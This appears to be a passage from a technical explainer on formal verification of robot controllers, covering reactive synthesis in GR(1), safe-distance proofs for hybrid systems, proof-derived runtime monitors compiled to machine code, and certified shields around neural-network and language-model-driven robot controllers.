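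4. (1, 2) is now winning. The robot waits while the person stays, which cannot last forever. When the person steps into S, the robot enters cell 2, and (2, S) is winning.
5. (1, S) is winning too. If the person stays in S, the robot enters cell 2. If the person returns to cell 2, the position is (1, 2), which step 4 has already dealt with.

All five positions are now winning, and the calculation also gives the strategy. The robot enters cell 2 as soon as it is free, continues to cell 3, and otherwise waits. This works only because the robot moves second, after seeing the person's move. If it had to commit first, it could never safely leave cell 1.

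### Specifications a computer can handle

Real problems have far more positions, and for unrestricted temporal logic the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Practical tools therefore accept only formulas of a certain shape, known as generalized reactivity (1) or GR(1). *Reactive Task and Motion Planning for Robust Whole-Body Dynamic Locomotion* (2018), which uses GR(1) to plan how a robot moves its whole body through confined spaces, gives the general form. With one formula of each kind, it is

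(I_e ∧ G T_e ∧ G F J_e) ⇒ (I_r ∧ G T_r ∧ G F J_r)

where ∧ means "and", e stands for the environment and r for the robot. I describes the start, T is a rule for each step, and J is a goal to reach again and again. Each side can have several rules and goals. The corridor game fits this form:

| | Environment (assumed) | Robot (guaranteed) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (I) | The person is in cell 2 | The robot is in cell 1 |
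| Every step (T) | The person moves only between cell 2 and S, and never into the robot's cell | The robot moves at most one cell, and never into an occupied one |
| Again and again (J) | The person is in S | The robot is in cell 3 |

The robot can satisfy its goal by staying in cell 3 once it gets there.

For this class, the algorithm that Kress-Gazit and colleagues use takes time of order n³, where n is the number of states. That rate is manageable, but the number of states grows as quickly here as in model checking. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, they generated strategies with a few hundred states in a few seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems* describes how to handle larger problems of a suitable structure by planning over a limited stretch at a time.

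The restriction rules out some requirements, such as F G p, which means that p eventually becomes true and stays true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that they could express or translate most of the specifications they came across, but translation can change the meaning slightly. For example, the charging requirement G (battery_low ⇒ F charging) is not in GR(1) form. An engineer might instead write G F (charging ∨ ¬battery_low), where ∨ means "or", but a robot also satisfies this formula if its low-battery signal turns off without any charging. Writing such formulas takes practice, and some researchers now use language models to translate ordinary language into them.

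The largest example in the 2009 paper is a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points on a map of 35 regions. It attracts them with a bone, a piece of yarn and a flute, and must follow ten rules. At first the tool could not generate a controller, because three of the rules could conflict. One required the robot to start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, another required the same for cats unless it was herding a mouse, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at once, the robot could not obey all three. Kress-Gazit and colleagues added an exception to the rule about cats, and the tool then generated a controller. In a hand-written program, the conflict could have gone unnoticed until a dog and a cat appeared together.

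When the robot cannot win, some tools compute a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment can defeat the robot. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) used such a tool. In the corridor game without the assumption, the counter-strategy is to stay in cell 2. Tumova and colleagues list several responses: revise the specification, look for the behaviour that violates it least, give the robot new skills, or add assumptions. Adding an assumption is tempting because it takes one line and no new hardware, but nobody has checked that the person on the phone will behave as assumed.

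### From cells to continuous motion

A strategy for the corridor may send the robot from cell 1 to cell 2, but the robot has to move continuously between them. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) showed how to turn a fixed discrete plan into continuous motion that satisfies the formula if the plan does. The 2009 paper does the same for strategies that react to sensors.

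A proof about the strategy carries over to the robot if, for every step the map allows from a cell i to a neighbouring cell j, a motion controller can take the robot from any point in i into j in a finite time without entering any other cell. The robot's path then runs through the same cells as the strategy, in the same order, so a formula about the order of cells that is true of the strategy is also true of the path. If a controller is missing, the proof about the strategy is still correct, but the robot may never complete that step.

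Kress-Gazit and colleagues divide the floor into convex polygons and construct the controllers by solving an equation on each polygon. The solution is like a slope that leads down to the exit edge from every point in the polygon. They model the robot as a point that can change to any velocity instantly. A robot that steers like a car would need different controllers, and the guarantee would still hold if such controllers exist. They may not exist for some robots. For example, a long delivery cart may be unable to turn from the corridor into an office, even though the map shows an open doorway.

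The assumption about velocity also hides a problem in the corridor game. Suppose the robot is driving towards cell 2 at 1 metre a second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and is 10 centimetres from the boundary when the person steps back into that cell. By the braking formula v²/2a, the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop, so it enters an occupied cell. This could not happen in the game, because a step took no time and the person could not move during it. An engineer could count the last 25 centimetres of cell 1 as part of cell 2, but would then have to make the stronger assumption that the person stays out of cell 2 while the robot is in that strip.

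Timing matters for other actions as well. In one of the 2009 examples, a robot searches a map of 12 regions for a character called Nemo and must turn on its camera when it finds him. The robot senses continuously as it moves, but with the kind of strategy used in the paper, it may start an action only when it enters its next region. The camera could then come on some seconds late, even though the strategy meets the specification at every step.

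### When the person never moves

The guarantee lapses when an assumption fails, and what the robot then does depends on which assumption it is.

If the person stays in cell 2 forever, the delivery guarantee becomes vacuous, as the waiting requirement did earlier. The robot still keeps out of the occupied cell, because that rule applies to every move whether or not the person ever leaves.

A violation of one of the environment's step rules has a more abrupt effect. Somebody might pick up the robot and move it to another room, or the Nemo sensor might respond in a region where the specification excludes it. The strategy then most likely has no next move, and the program halts. Halting is acceptable in an office corridor but could be dangerous on a level crossing.

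The 2009 method also assumes perfect sensors. As with the stuck battery gauge, nothing halts when a detector misses the person, and the strategy sends the robot into cell 2.

The robot's own behavior can also make an assumption false. Suppose the side room opens off cell 1, where the robot is waiting, rather than off cell 2. The person wants to leave but will not step into the robot's cell, so as long as the robot stands still, the person never reaches S. This makes the assumption false and the formula true, so the robot meets its specification by trapping the person in the corridor. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can satisfy its specification this way. A synthesis tool can produce such a strategy unless the engineer adds a rule against it, such as requiring the robot to back away when it is blocking the exit.

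Tumova and colleagues describe a different approach to assumptions, which they tried on a model of an underwater vehicle. Assuming that ocean currents are weak risks losing the vehicle, but assuming that they are very strong may leave no possible plan. They therefore computed the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle could still satisfy its specification, together with the control strategy that achieves this. If the day's conditions can be measured, the operator can compare them with this limit to decide whether to launch, rather than rely on an assumption made months earlier.

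In another of their examples, robots move free-floating objects by bumping into them, as they might in a space station. The plan relied on a simplified model of the collisions. On a physical test platform, the robots had to replan and correct their motion as they went to meet the specification. Tumova and colleagues say that one of the field's central open problems is synthesis that handles such changes without losing its guarantees.

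### One query for many environments

An engineer who already has a strategy may want to know how it copes with obstacles in different places. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues check a drone's mission against a family of environments at once. They use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints and can also prove that none exist.

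The drone flies on a three-dimensional grid under fixed rules. It takes steps that bring it closer to its destination, climbs by one cell if an obstacle is in the way, and moves sideways to avoid a no-fly zone. The question for the solver is

∃θ ∃X: Run(X, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X, θ)

Here ∃ means "there exists", θ stands for the positions and sizes of all the obstacles and no-fly zones, and X stands for a flight of up to K steps. Run is true if the flight follows the drone's rules, and Φ is the requirement that the drone stays safe and lands at its destination within K steps. So the solver looks for an environment in the family where some flight violates the requirement. If it finds one, the engineer gets the layout and flight path to study. If it proves that none exists, the mission is safe in every environment in the family for flights of up to K steps.

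Such families can be very large. Ul Ain and colleagues list ranges for obstacles away from the drone's usual route. These ranges allow about 224 million arrangements of one obstacle and one no-fly zone, and about 50 quadrillion arrangements of two of each. On a grid of 125 × 125 × 125 cells, the slowest completed query took 16.43 seconds. Each query covers one family with its own limits, and the evaluation needed thousands of queries.

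These results do not show that the drone's avoidance manoeuvres work. In the safe case that Ul Ain and colleagues describe in detail, the two obstacles and two no-fly zones all lay at a y-coordinate of 38 or more, while the drone never went beyond 28. The solver proved that the drone could not hit anything, but this was already clear from the coordinates. On the three largest grids, every query with obstacles or no-fly zones near the route produced a violation. In one of these queries, the solver took 0.41 seconds to place a no-fly zone across the drone's path. This is useful for finding faults in the drone's rules, but showing that the manoeuvres work would require a family of cases with obstacles on the route in which the drone always gets through.

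The model also leaves out moving obstacles, speed and what happens between grid points. The drone's rules take the obstacles' true positions as input, so even a successful proof would not cover a drone that fails to detect an obstacle.

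## Proofs about motion and the code that issues motor commands

In the corridor game, the robot's step from one cell to the next took no time. A real step takes a second or two, and the robot can hit something on the way. Its program reads the sensors and chooses an acceleration perhaps ten times a second. Between readings, the robot keeps moving under the last command, and at 1 metre a second it travels ten centimetres before the program can change anything. Engineers call a system that combines decisions at intervals with continuous motion a hybrid system. A proof about such a system has to cover the program and the physics together.

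### A loop that may run forever

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, describe a robot and its surroundings as a single program:

(ctrl; dyn)*

Here ctrl is the robot's decision, and dyn is a set of differential equations for the motion that follows, which lasts for any time up to ε. The semicolon means "and then", and the star means any number of repetitions. The robot may always brake at full power, and it may stay where it is if it is stationary. It may also choose a new curve and accelerate if its distance from the nearest obstacle passes a test. The model does not specify which curve the robot chooses or why, so the proof covers any navigation software whose choices satisfy the test.

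The theorem has the form

start ⇒ [(ctrl; dyn)*] safe

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Nobody can go through all the runs one by one, so the proof uses a loop invariant. This is a condition J that meets three requirements:

- J is true at the start.
- If J is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards.
- Whenever J is true, the robot is safe.

The robot is therefore safe after any number of passes. This includes the moments between decisions, because dyn may end at any moment up to ε.

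"The robot has not collided" is too weak to serve as J, because it is still true of a robot that is already too close to a wall to brake. For a fixed obstacle at distance d, Mitsch and colleagues instead require d to exceed the braking distance:

d > v²/(2b)

where v is the robot's speed and b is the deceleration its brakes can be relied on to deliver.

### How far from a wall is far enough

Suppose the robot is driving straight at a wall. Braking keeps the invariant true, because every centimetre the robot travels while braking shortens its stopping distance by a centimetre. Standing still also keeps it true, since nothing changes, so acceleration is the only case left to check.

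If the robot accelerates at its maximum rate A for a time t, its speed rises to v + At and it travels vt + At²/2. For the invariant to be true afterwards, the remaining distance must exceed the new stopping distance:

d − (vt + At²/2) > (v + At)²/(2b)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives v²/(2b) + (A/b)(vt + At²/2). Moving the distance travelled to that side as well gives

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt)

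The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst case is t = ε, the longest time the robot can go without a new decision. The robot may therefore accelerate only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If the corridor robot drives at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, accelerates at up to 1 metre per second squared and decides every 0.1 seconds (ε), the first term is 0.25 metres and the second is 1.5 × 0.105 = 0.1575 metres, so the safe distance is about 0.41 metres. A robot that braked at once would need only 0.25 metres. The other 0.16 metres are needed because the program may have just chosen to accelerate and cannot choose again for 0.1 seconds. If ε had no upper limit, no distance would be safe, because the program might never run again.

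The proof leaves v, b, A and ε as symbols, so it holds for all their values. An engineer who fits better brakes has to recalculate the distance but does not need a new proof.

On a curve, the robot's exact position involves sines and cosines, and a prover can't always decide arithmetic that includes them. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this with differential invariants, which are conditions that the motion can be proved to preserve without solving its equations. The most important one here is that the robot stays inside a square around its last position, with a half-width equal to the distance it has driven. This bound can be very cautious. A robot that drives at 4 metres a second around a circle 2 metres in circumference never gets more than 64 centimetres from where it started, but after one second the square extends 4 metres in each direction. They therefore proved a second test, based on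 the obstacle's distance from the circle, and the robot may use whichever test is less restrictive.

The theorem prover, KeYmaera, carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. People supplied the invariants, which no algorithm can find for every hybrid system, and simplified some of the arithmetic. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists other systems that researchers have analysed with KeYmaera, including a European train control protocol, car controllers and aircraft collision avoidance.

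### When the obstacle can walk

A person can walk towards the robot while it is stopping. The robot may take up to ε to react and then (v + Aε)/b to brake, which for the corridor robot is 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65 seconds. If V is the highest speed at which anybody moves, the person can cover

V(v/b + (A/b + 1)ε)

in that time. At 1.5 metres a second this is 0.975 metres, and the safe distance rises from 0.41 to about 1.38 metres. For a child running at 3 metres a second it would be 2.36 metres.

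Such distances slow a robot down considerably. Mitsch and colleagues calculate the top safe speed of a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared and decides every 0.05 seconds. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, the limit is 1.48 metres per second if the obstacle is fixed, but only 0.77 if obstacles can move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance, the limit is 0.61 metres per second with fixed obstacles and just over 0.1 with moving ones. A more powerful robot that decides every 0.1 seconds could not go through the doorway at all if obstacles can move at 2 metres per second.

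Some of this caution comes from assuming that the robot accelerates as hard as it can. A refined test uses the acceleration the robot has chosen. If the corridor robot keeps its speed constant, it needs 1.25 metres instead of 1.38.

### Four grades of guarantee

Even at 1.38 metres, the theorem does not rule out a collision. Somebody can always walk into a stationary robot, and no controller can prevent that. What Mitsch and colleagues prove is

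v ≠ 0 ⇒ d > 0

In other words, if a collision occurs, the robot is stationary. They call this passive safety. It is one of four guarantees, each with its own assumptions about everybody else:

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never collides | Never move |
| Passive safety | It is stationary if a collision occurs | Never exceed the speed V |
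| Passive friendly safety | It also stops early enough for others to avoid it | Never exceed V, react within a time τ and brake with at least b_o |
| Passive orientation safety | It is passively safe towards whatever it could see when it chose its curve | Never exceed V and, if out of its sight, keep clear of it |

Passive safety allows a robot to pull out in front of somebody hurrying along the corridor and stop dead, as long as it has stopped before they run into it. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the person's own stopping distance, V²/(2b_o) + τV, to the required clearance. If people react within 0.6 seconds and slow down at 3 metres per second squared, the corridor robot needs another 1.275 metres, for a total of about 2.66 metres.

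The assumptions get stronger because the guarantee now depends on what the person does. The proof shows that the person has at least one way to stop in time, and if they don't take it, Mitsch and colleagues hold them responsible. Someone talking on the phone may well take longer than 0.6 seconds to notice a robot. An engineer who assumes pedestrians are attentive gets a shorter distance from an equally valid proof, so the choice of the reaction time τ deserves as much scrutiny as the proof.

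Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see in every direction. Without it, a robot with somebody close behind would have to stop, even if its planned curve led away from them. But it requires the robot to always be able to stop within the area it can see, because an obstacle could be just outside.

A robot that never moves is passively safe, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can reach its goal. In one theorem it drives along a clear, straight lane and always stops inside a goal region before a deadline. The deadline has to leave time to accelerate, drive there, brake and react to the order. For the corridor robot, starting from rest 10 metres from the region and approaching at 1 metre a second, it must be longer than

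1 + 10 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 11.6 seconds

The region must also be more than 35 centimetres long, or the robot might overshoot. A planner can then chain such drives, which gives the tactical level the kind of motion controller its proofs assumed. The theorems need further assumptions when other people are around. To prove that the robot crosses an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues assume that the other party never stops moving, but the person on the phone does stop.

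### Errors in measurement and braking

The proofs so far assume that the robot's position and speed are measured exactly and that its brakes deliver what the program orders. Mitsch and colleagues relax each of these assumptions in turn and prove passive safety again. If the measured position may be wrong by up to Δ_p, the safe distance grows by Δ_p. If the measured speed may be wrong by up to Δ_v, the formula uses the measured speed plus Δ_v throughout. If the wheels may deliver only a fraction Δ_a of the acceleration or braking ordered, the formula replaces the braking rate b with bΔ_a but keeps the full acceleration A, since the robot may accelerate on a dry floor and then have to brake on a wet one.

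For the corridor robot and a person walking at up to 1.5 metres a second, the results are:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| No errors | 1.38 m |
| Position known to within 10 cm | 1.48 m |
| Speed known to within 0.1 m/s | 1.53 m |
| Brakes may deliver only half the ordered deceleration | 2.51 m |

Brakes matter far more than sensors here, because weak brakes lengthen the stop and also give the person more time to approach.

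The proofs require hard limits on sensor errors, but many sensors don't have any. An engineer can use a statistical limit instead, such as two standard deviations, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability, which may be low. If the errors follow a normal distribution and each reading is independent, about one reading in twenty has an error larger than two standard deviations. At ten readings a second, that happens about once every two seconds.

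Even these versions assume that the robot can always detect whether it is standing still and that it has the obstacle's correct position. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in measured obstacle distance for future work, though they expect them to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's own position.

### A monitor derived from the proof

All of these theorems are about a model. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, links the model to a real robot. It derives a formula from the proved model, along with a proof that the formula is correct. A program can evaluate this formula while the robot runs. The formula compares two successive samples of the sensor readings and commands, and is true only if the model could have produced the change between them.

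Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give an example simple enough to follow in full. Their robot sets its speed directly and, in the model, stops instantly. It may drive at any speed up to V if its distance d from the obstacle is at least εV, because it cannot travel further than that before its next decision. Otherwise it must stop. Apart from some bookkeeping, the monitor for the controller is

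(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

where v⁺ is the proposed speed. The proposal can come from any program, including a neural network. If the formula is false, a fallback sets the speed to zero, and Bohrer and colleagues prove that this is safe. The monitor and the fallback together make up a shield.

A separate monitor checks the physical world:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

Here t⁺ is the time since the last decision and d⁺ is the new distance. If this formula is false, something has happened that the model excludes, such as a late reading or an obstacle that jumped towards the robot. No fallback can then be verified, because the proof's assumptions are false. The verified program leaves its loop and passes control to unverified recovery code.

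This second formula is quite permissive. It sets only a lower limit on the distance, so a faulty reading that jumps from 10 centimetres to 2 metres passes. It also does little to detect failed brakes. Once the program has ordered a stop, v is zero and the formula requires only that d⁺ be at least zero, so a robot that keeps rolling triggers no alarm until d⁺ falls below zero. The theorem that the robot is safe until the monitor reports a violation still holds, but the report comes too late to be useful.

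Bohrer and colleagues keep only the monitor conditions that are necessary for the safety proof. A monitor that checked for the model's exact trajectory would raise constant alarms, since real sensor readings always deviate a little. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

### From formula to machine code

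A ModelPlex monitor is a correct formula that still has to be turned into a program. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the formula uses real numbers, which a computer can't handle exactly. A rounding error could make a distance slightly below εV appear slightly above it. VeriPhy solves this problem with a chain of proofs from the model to machine code.

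The method begins with a safety proof in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. KeYmaera X also proves that the monitors and the fallback, combined into one program, keep the robot safe. Such proofs run to about 200,000 steps. A second program rechecks them, which takes 6.5 seconds for the example. Bohrer and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that this checker accepts only true statements, as long as the arithmetic in their proofs is right.

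VeriPhy next replaces each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers that enclose it, so a comparison can return "true", "false" or "unknown". If the distance lies between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres and the limit is 5.5, the result is "unknown", and the program uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the integer calculation returns "true", the original formula is true.

Finally, a compiler called CakeML translates the program into machine code for ordinary processors. Its developers had already proved that the machine code does what the source program prescribes. Together, the proofs show that the robot is in a safe state as long as the program doesn't report a violation or run out of memory, and the robot's sensors and motors work as described.

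*A component based hybrid systems verification and implementation* describes a tool chain that also starts from models proved in KeYmaera X but translates them into C code without proving the translation correct. A mistake in that translation could produce code that lacks the properties proved for the model.

With Anand and Knepper's ROSCoq (2015), engineers instead write the specification, the robot's program and the proof in one proof assistant, Coq, and generate running code from the result. ROSCoq avoids rounding by using constructive reals, numbers that a program can calculate to any precision it needs. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that Coq gives engineers more freedom in their models and verified controllers, but point out that ROSCoq doesn't derive monitors automatically and that its machine code isn't verified. Users of a ROSCoq robot therefore have to trust the compiler, and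 they get no warning when the world doesn't match the model unless an engineer has written a monitor to detect this.

### Driving a small robot at an obstacle

Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy's generated code on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot's top speed is 25 centimetres a second, and its control loop takes 180 to 220 milliseconds. With ε at 220 milliseconds, εV is 5.5 centimetres. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it, at speeds from 10 to 25 centimetres a second.

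One controller behaved correctly and stopped by itself, but the other jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The monitor detected this, and the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, stopping the robot about 2.6 centimetres away. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. In simulation, the monitor also detected large sensor errors and an obstacle that attacked the robot.

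The trials show that the monitor lets the robot get close to an obstacle before intervening, and that 32-bit integers are precise enough. The trials are weaker evidence of safety, because Bohrer and colleagues plot individual runs without giving a failure rate, and because many mistakes would do no harm at the robot's low speed.

Some of the safety came from adjustments made by hand. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 centimetres, so the distance reading includes a margin for that. The theorem also treats every reading as exact, but the sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres in either direction, so the robot keeps a further margin of about that size. The sensor detects obstacles only about 94% of the time, and no margin helps when it misses one.

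Later work has made the models more realistic. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) model a robot that accelerates and follows curves between waypoints. They prove that it stays safe and reaches its waypoints, and use VeriPhy to extend both guarantees to machine code. The guarantees require safely chosen waypoints, but not a trustworthy controller or plan. The physical assumptions held in their experiments, though there was a trade-off between complying with the model and driving well. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports follow-up work that treats control as a game, which makes the generated programs more robust and allows a wider range of models.

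### What the proofs take for granted

A robot that runs VeriPhy code still depends on many things that no theorem in the chain establishes:

| Component | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Tyres, brakes and floor | The robot stops within the distance the model allows |
| Sensors and their drivers | Each reading matches the world |
| Motors and their drivers | The motors carry out each command |
| Timing | The loop runs at least once every ε seconds |
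| Processor and memory | The chip executes the code correctly, and the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory |
| Proof tools | The cores of two proof assistants, the arithmetic solvers, a hand-written parser and a translation by hand from one proof assistant to the other contain no relevant mistakes |

The proof tools are probably the least serious of these concerns. The cores of the two proof assistants total about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and because a second program rechecks the KeYmaera X proof, a mistake in one core is not enough for a false theorem to be accepted. The arithmetic is a weaker point, since the checker accepts the solvers' answers without proof. Methods for producing checkable proofs of such answers existed in 2018, but Bohrer and colleagues considered making them fast enough an open problem. A verified operating-system kernel can protect the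 monitor's memory.

Drivers are more likely to cause trouble. Bohrer and colleagues describe in about 150 lines of logic what the connections to the outside world should do, but whoever builds the robot writes the drivers in an ordinary programming language. Nothing checks the drivers against that description. If the distance driver reported every distance as ten times too long, an obstacle 5 centimetres away would appear half a metre away. Both monitors' checks would pass, and the robot would drive into the obstacle at full speed.

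Timing also depends on hardware and software that the proof doesn't cover. On the GoPiGo3, ε was equal to the slowest cycle observed, which left no margin for a slower one. The generated program cleans up its memory after every cycle to keep its timing predictable. If a cycle is late, the second monitor reports it at the next sample. But if the program freezes, there is no next sample, and the motors may keep following their last command unless separate hardware cuts the power.

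The proofs also don't cover anything the model leaves out. The models in this section, for example, describe a flat floor with no stairs. In 2026, Tumova and colleagues still listed perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that do not hold in practice. ModelPlex can detect some mismatches between the model and reality while the robot runs, but only in quantities that the model includes and the sensors measure. At the top of a staircase, the corridor robot's distance sensor would detect no obstacle, and the verified controller could accelerate.

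## Learned controllers and checks made at run time

With a ModelPlex monitor, a neural network can propose any speed, because the robot carries it out only if it satisfies a short formula. The formulas in the last section were for a robot driving straight at one obstacle. Robots that have arms or legs, or that move through crowded rooms, need more elaborate checks. An engineer may also want to know before deployment how often a network will need correcting.

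### Does any input produce a forbidden output?

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so one can prove things about it. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give the question that a verifier answers. In slightly changed notation, it is

∃x: region(x) ∧ forbidden(N(x))

Here N is the network, "region" is a set of inputs, such as all those in which a person is near, and "forbidden" is the set of outputs that the specification rules out. As in Ul Ain and colleagues' drone queries, any x in the region for which N(x) is forbidden is a counterexample, and a proof that no such x exists covers every input in the region.

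Suppose a tiny network sets the corridor robot's speed v when somebody is near. Its inputs are the distance d to the person, in metres, and a number c between −1 and 1 from a larger model, where −1 means "stop" and 1 means "go on". It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, d + 0.1c)

h₂ = max(0, d − 0.1)

v = h₁ − h₂

The requirement is that v never exceeds 0.3 metres a second when d is at most 0.4. The simplest way to check this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers:

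| Distance d | h₁ | h₂ | v is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first row's bound of 0.5 metres a second is above the limit, but this doesn't show that the network breaks the requirement, because no actual input produces that speed. The largest h₁ occurs only at 0.4 metres and the smallest h₂ only at 0.1 metres or less, so they never occur together. Splitting the range into pieces reduces this overestimate. The other three rows together cover every distance up to 0.4 metres, and their bounds are all at most 0.3 metres a second, so the network meets the requirement whatever number the larger model sends.

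Splitting the input ranges can produce too many boxes to check. For a network with 27 inputs, halving each range once gives 2²⁷, or about 134 million, boxes. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds and choose their splits carefully, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

The size of the largest network that can be verified depends on the region and the property being checked. Corsi and colleagues write that all existing verifiers can handle only relatively small networks, far smaller than any modern foundation model. One version of the network they verify has about 2,000 weights, while the backbone of the vision-language-action model they connect to it has about 256 million, or 125,000 times as many.

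Size is one obstacle, and another is defining the region of inputs to check. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a person standing too close.

### A small network with the last word

Corsi and colleagues avoid both obstacles by dividing the controller in two. In their system, FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a large model reads the camera image and the instruction and produces a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers, each confined to the range from −1 to 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons receives z together with a few readings s from safety sensors, and picks the action. Only the small network needs verifying. Its safety properties have the form

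for every z: if s is in region R, the action is not one of those forbidden in R

The context vector z plays the same role as c in the two-neuron example. The property must hold for every possible z, so it covers cases where a large model misreads the instruction or hallucinates an open door.

The indoor task uses a simulated Stretch 2, a wheeled robot made by Hello Robot. The robot measures distances along eleven laser rays spread over the half-circle in front of it. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward about 6 centimetres. One of its five rules forbids driving forward when all three middle rays read 20 centimetres or less.

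Before deployment, a tool called ε-ProVe divides the small network's possible inputs into a region where it certifies the network as safe and a remainder where it can't. While the robot runs, actions in the certified region go straight to the wheels. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action first. These are the results in simulation:

| Task | Inputs certified | Verification time | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Actions replaced |
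|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on a square playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, purpose-built large model | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the disruption from shielding as minimal, which fits three of the rows, but the vision-language-action version lost 11.9 percentage points of success. The shield replaced only about one action in ninety, but an indoor episode can last 500 steps, so a few replacements at bad moments may be enough to make it fail. This version also had the larger certified share of the two indoor ones, so certified volume is a poor guide to how much a shield will disrupt the robot. As Corsi and colleagues point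 out, the disruption also depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what actions it proposes there.

### What FEARL's certificate depends on

The two-neuron table is a proof, whereas ε-ProVe's certificate is statistical. The tool also works with boxes, but it tests them using random samples of 3,500 points. If 0.5% of a box violated the property, a sample of that size would miss every violation only about once in 40 million tries. This gives 99.99% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified volume. That small fraction could still matter if it lay where the robot spends most of its time, so the theorem about the robot's violation rate multiplies the fraction by the highest concentration of the robot's visits.

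Corsi and colleagues also tried the system on a physical Stretch 2 in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. Over 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. These results are good evidence that the shield helps, but weaker evidence of how safe the robot is, since a robot that collided in 15% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision. The certificate for this version was also looser. It used 100 sample points, and Corsi and colleagues give its confidence as 97.6%. That figure is hard to reconcile with simple random sampling, where 100 points without a violation would support a limit of 0.5% with only about 39% confidence.

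In one run, the tracking system reported a wrong position, so the robot lost its way. It still avoided obstacles because the safety rules use only the laser readings.

The same readings are the weakest part of the guarantee. If a ray returns no valid signal, the software records 3 metres, the maximum, so a surface that doesn't reflect the laser counts as open floor. The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If a person steps to within 15 centimetres of a robot that had 3 metres of clear space, the first new scan brings a five-scan average down only to 2.43 metres, and it doesn't drop below 20 centimetres until the fifth. Until then, for nearly half a second, the verified network may drive forward without breaking any rule.

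The rules cover only what such sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues note, for example, that FEARL cannot handle the requirement that a glass cup should not stand near the edge of a table.

### One state instead of all of them

FEARL's verification took up to an hour because the tool had to cover every input the robot might receive. A run-time check covers only the current state and one proposed action, so it is usually far easier, however large the network is.

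Engineers can do much of the work in advance by computing a shield from a temporal-logic specification. A tool solves a game like the one in the corridor, except that an untrusted controller proposes the robot's moves. The tool finds the moves that keep the robot in winning positions, and at run time the shield only looks them up.

Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, built such a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in ordinary language. A language model translates an order such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits, which encode the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, the feet on the ground, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. With 131,072 possible actions and about a million possible surroundings, the game is large but finite. The specification includes rules such as

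G (slippery ⇒ speed ≤ 3)

G (slope > 8 ⇒ ¬gallop)

G (speed > 10 ⇒ F speed ≤ 5)

Rodríguez and Sánchez chose not to synthesise the whole controller this way because a finite model of how feet meet uneven ground would be either unmanageably large or far too crude.

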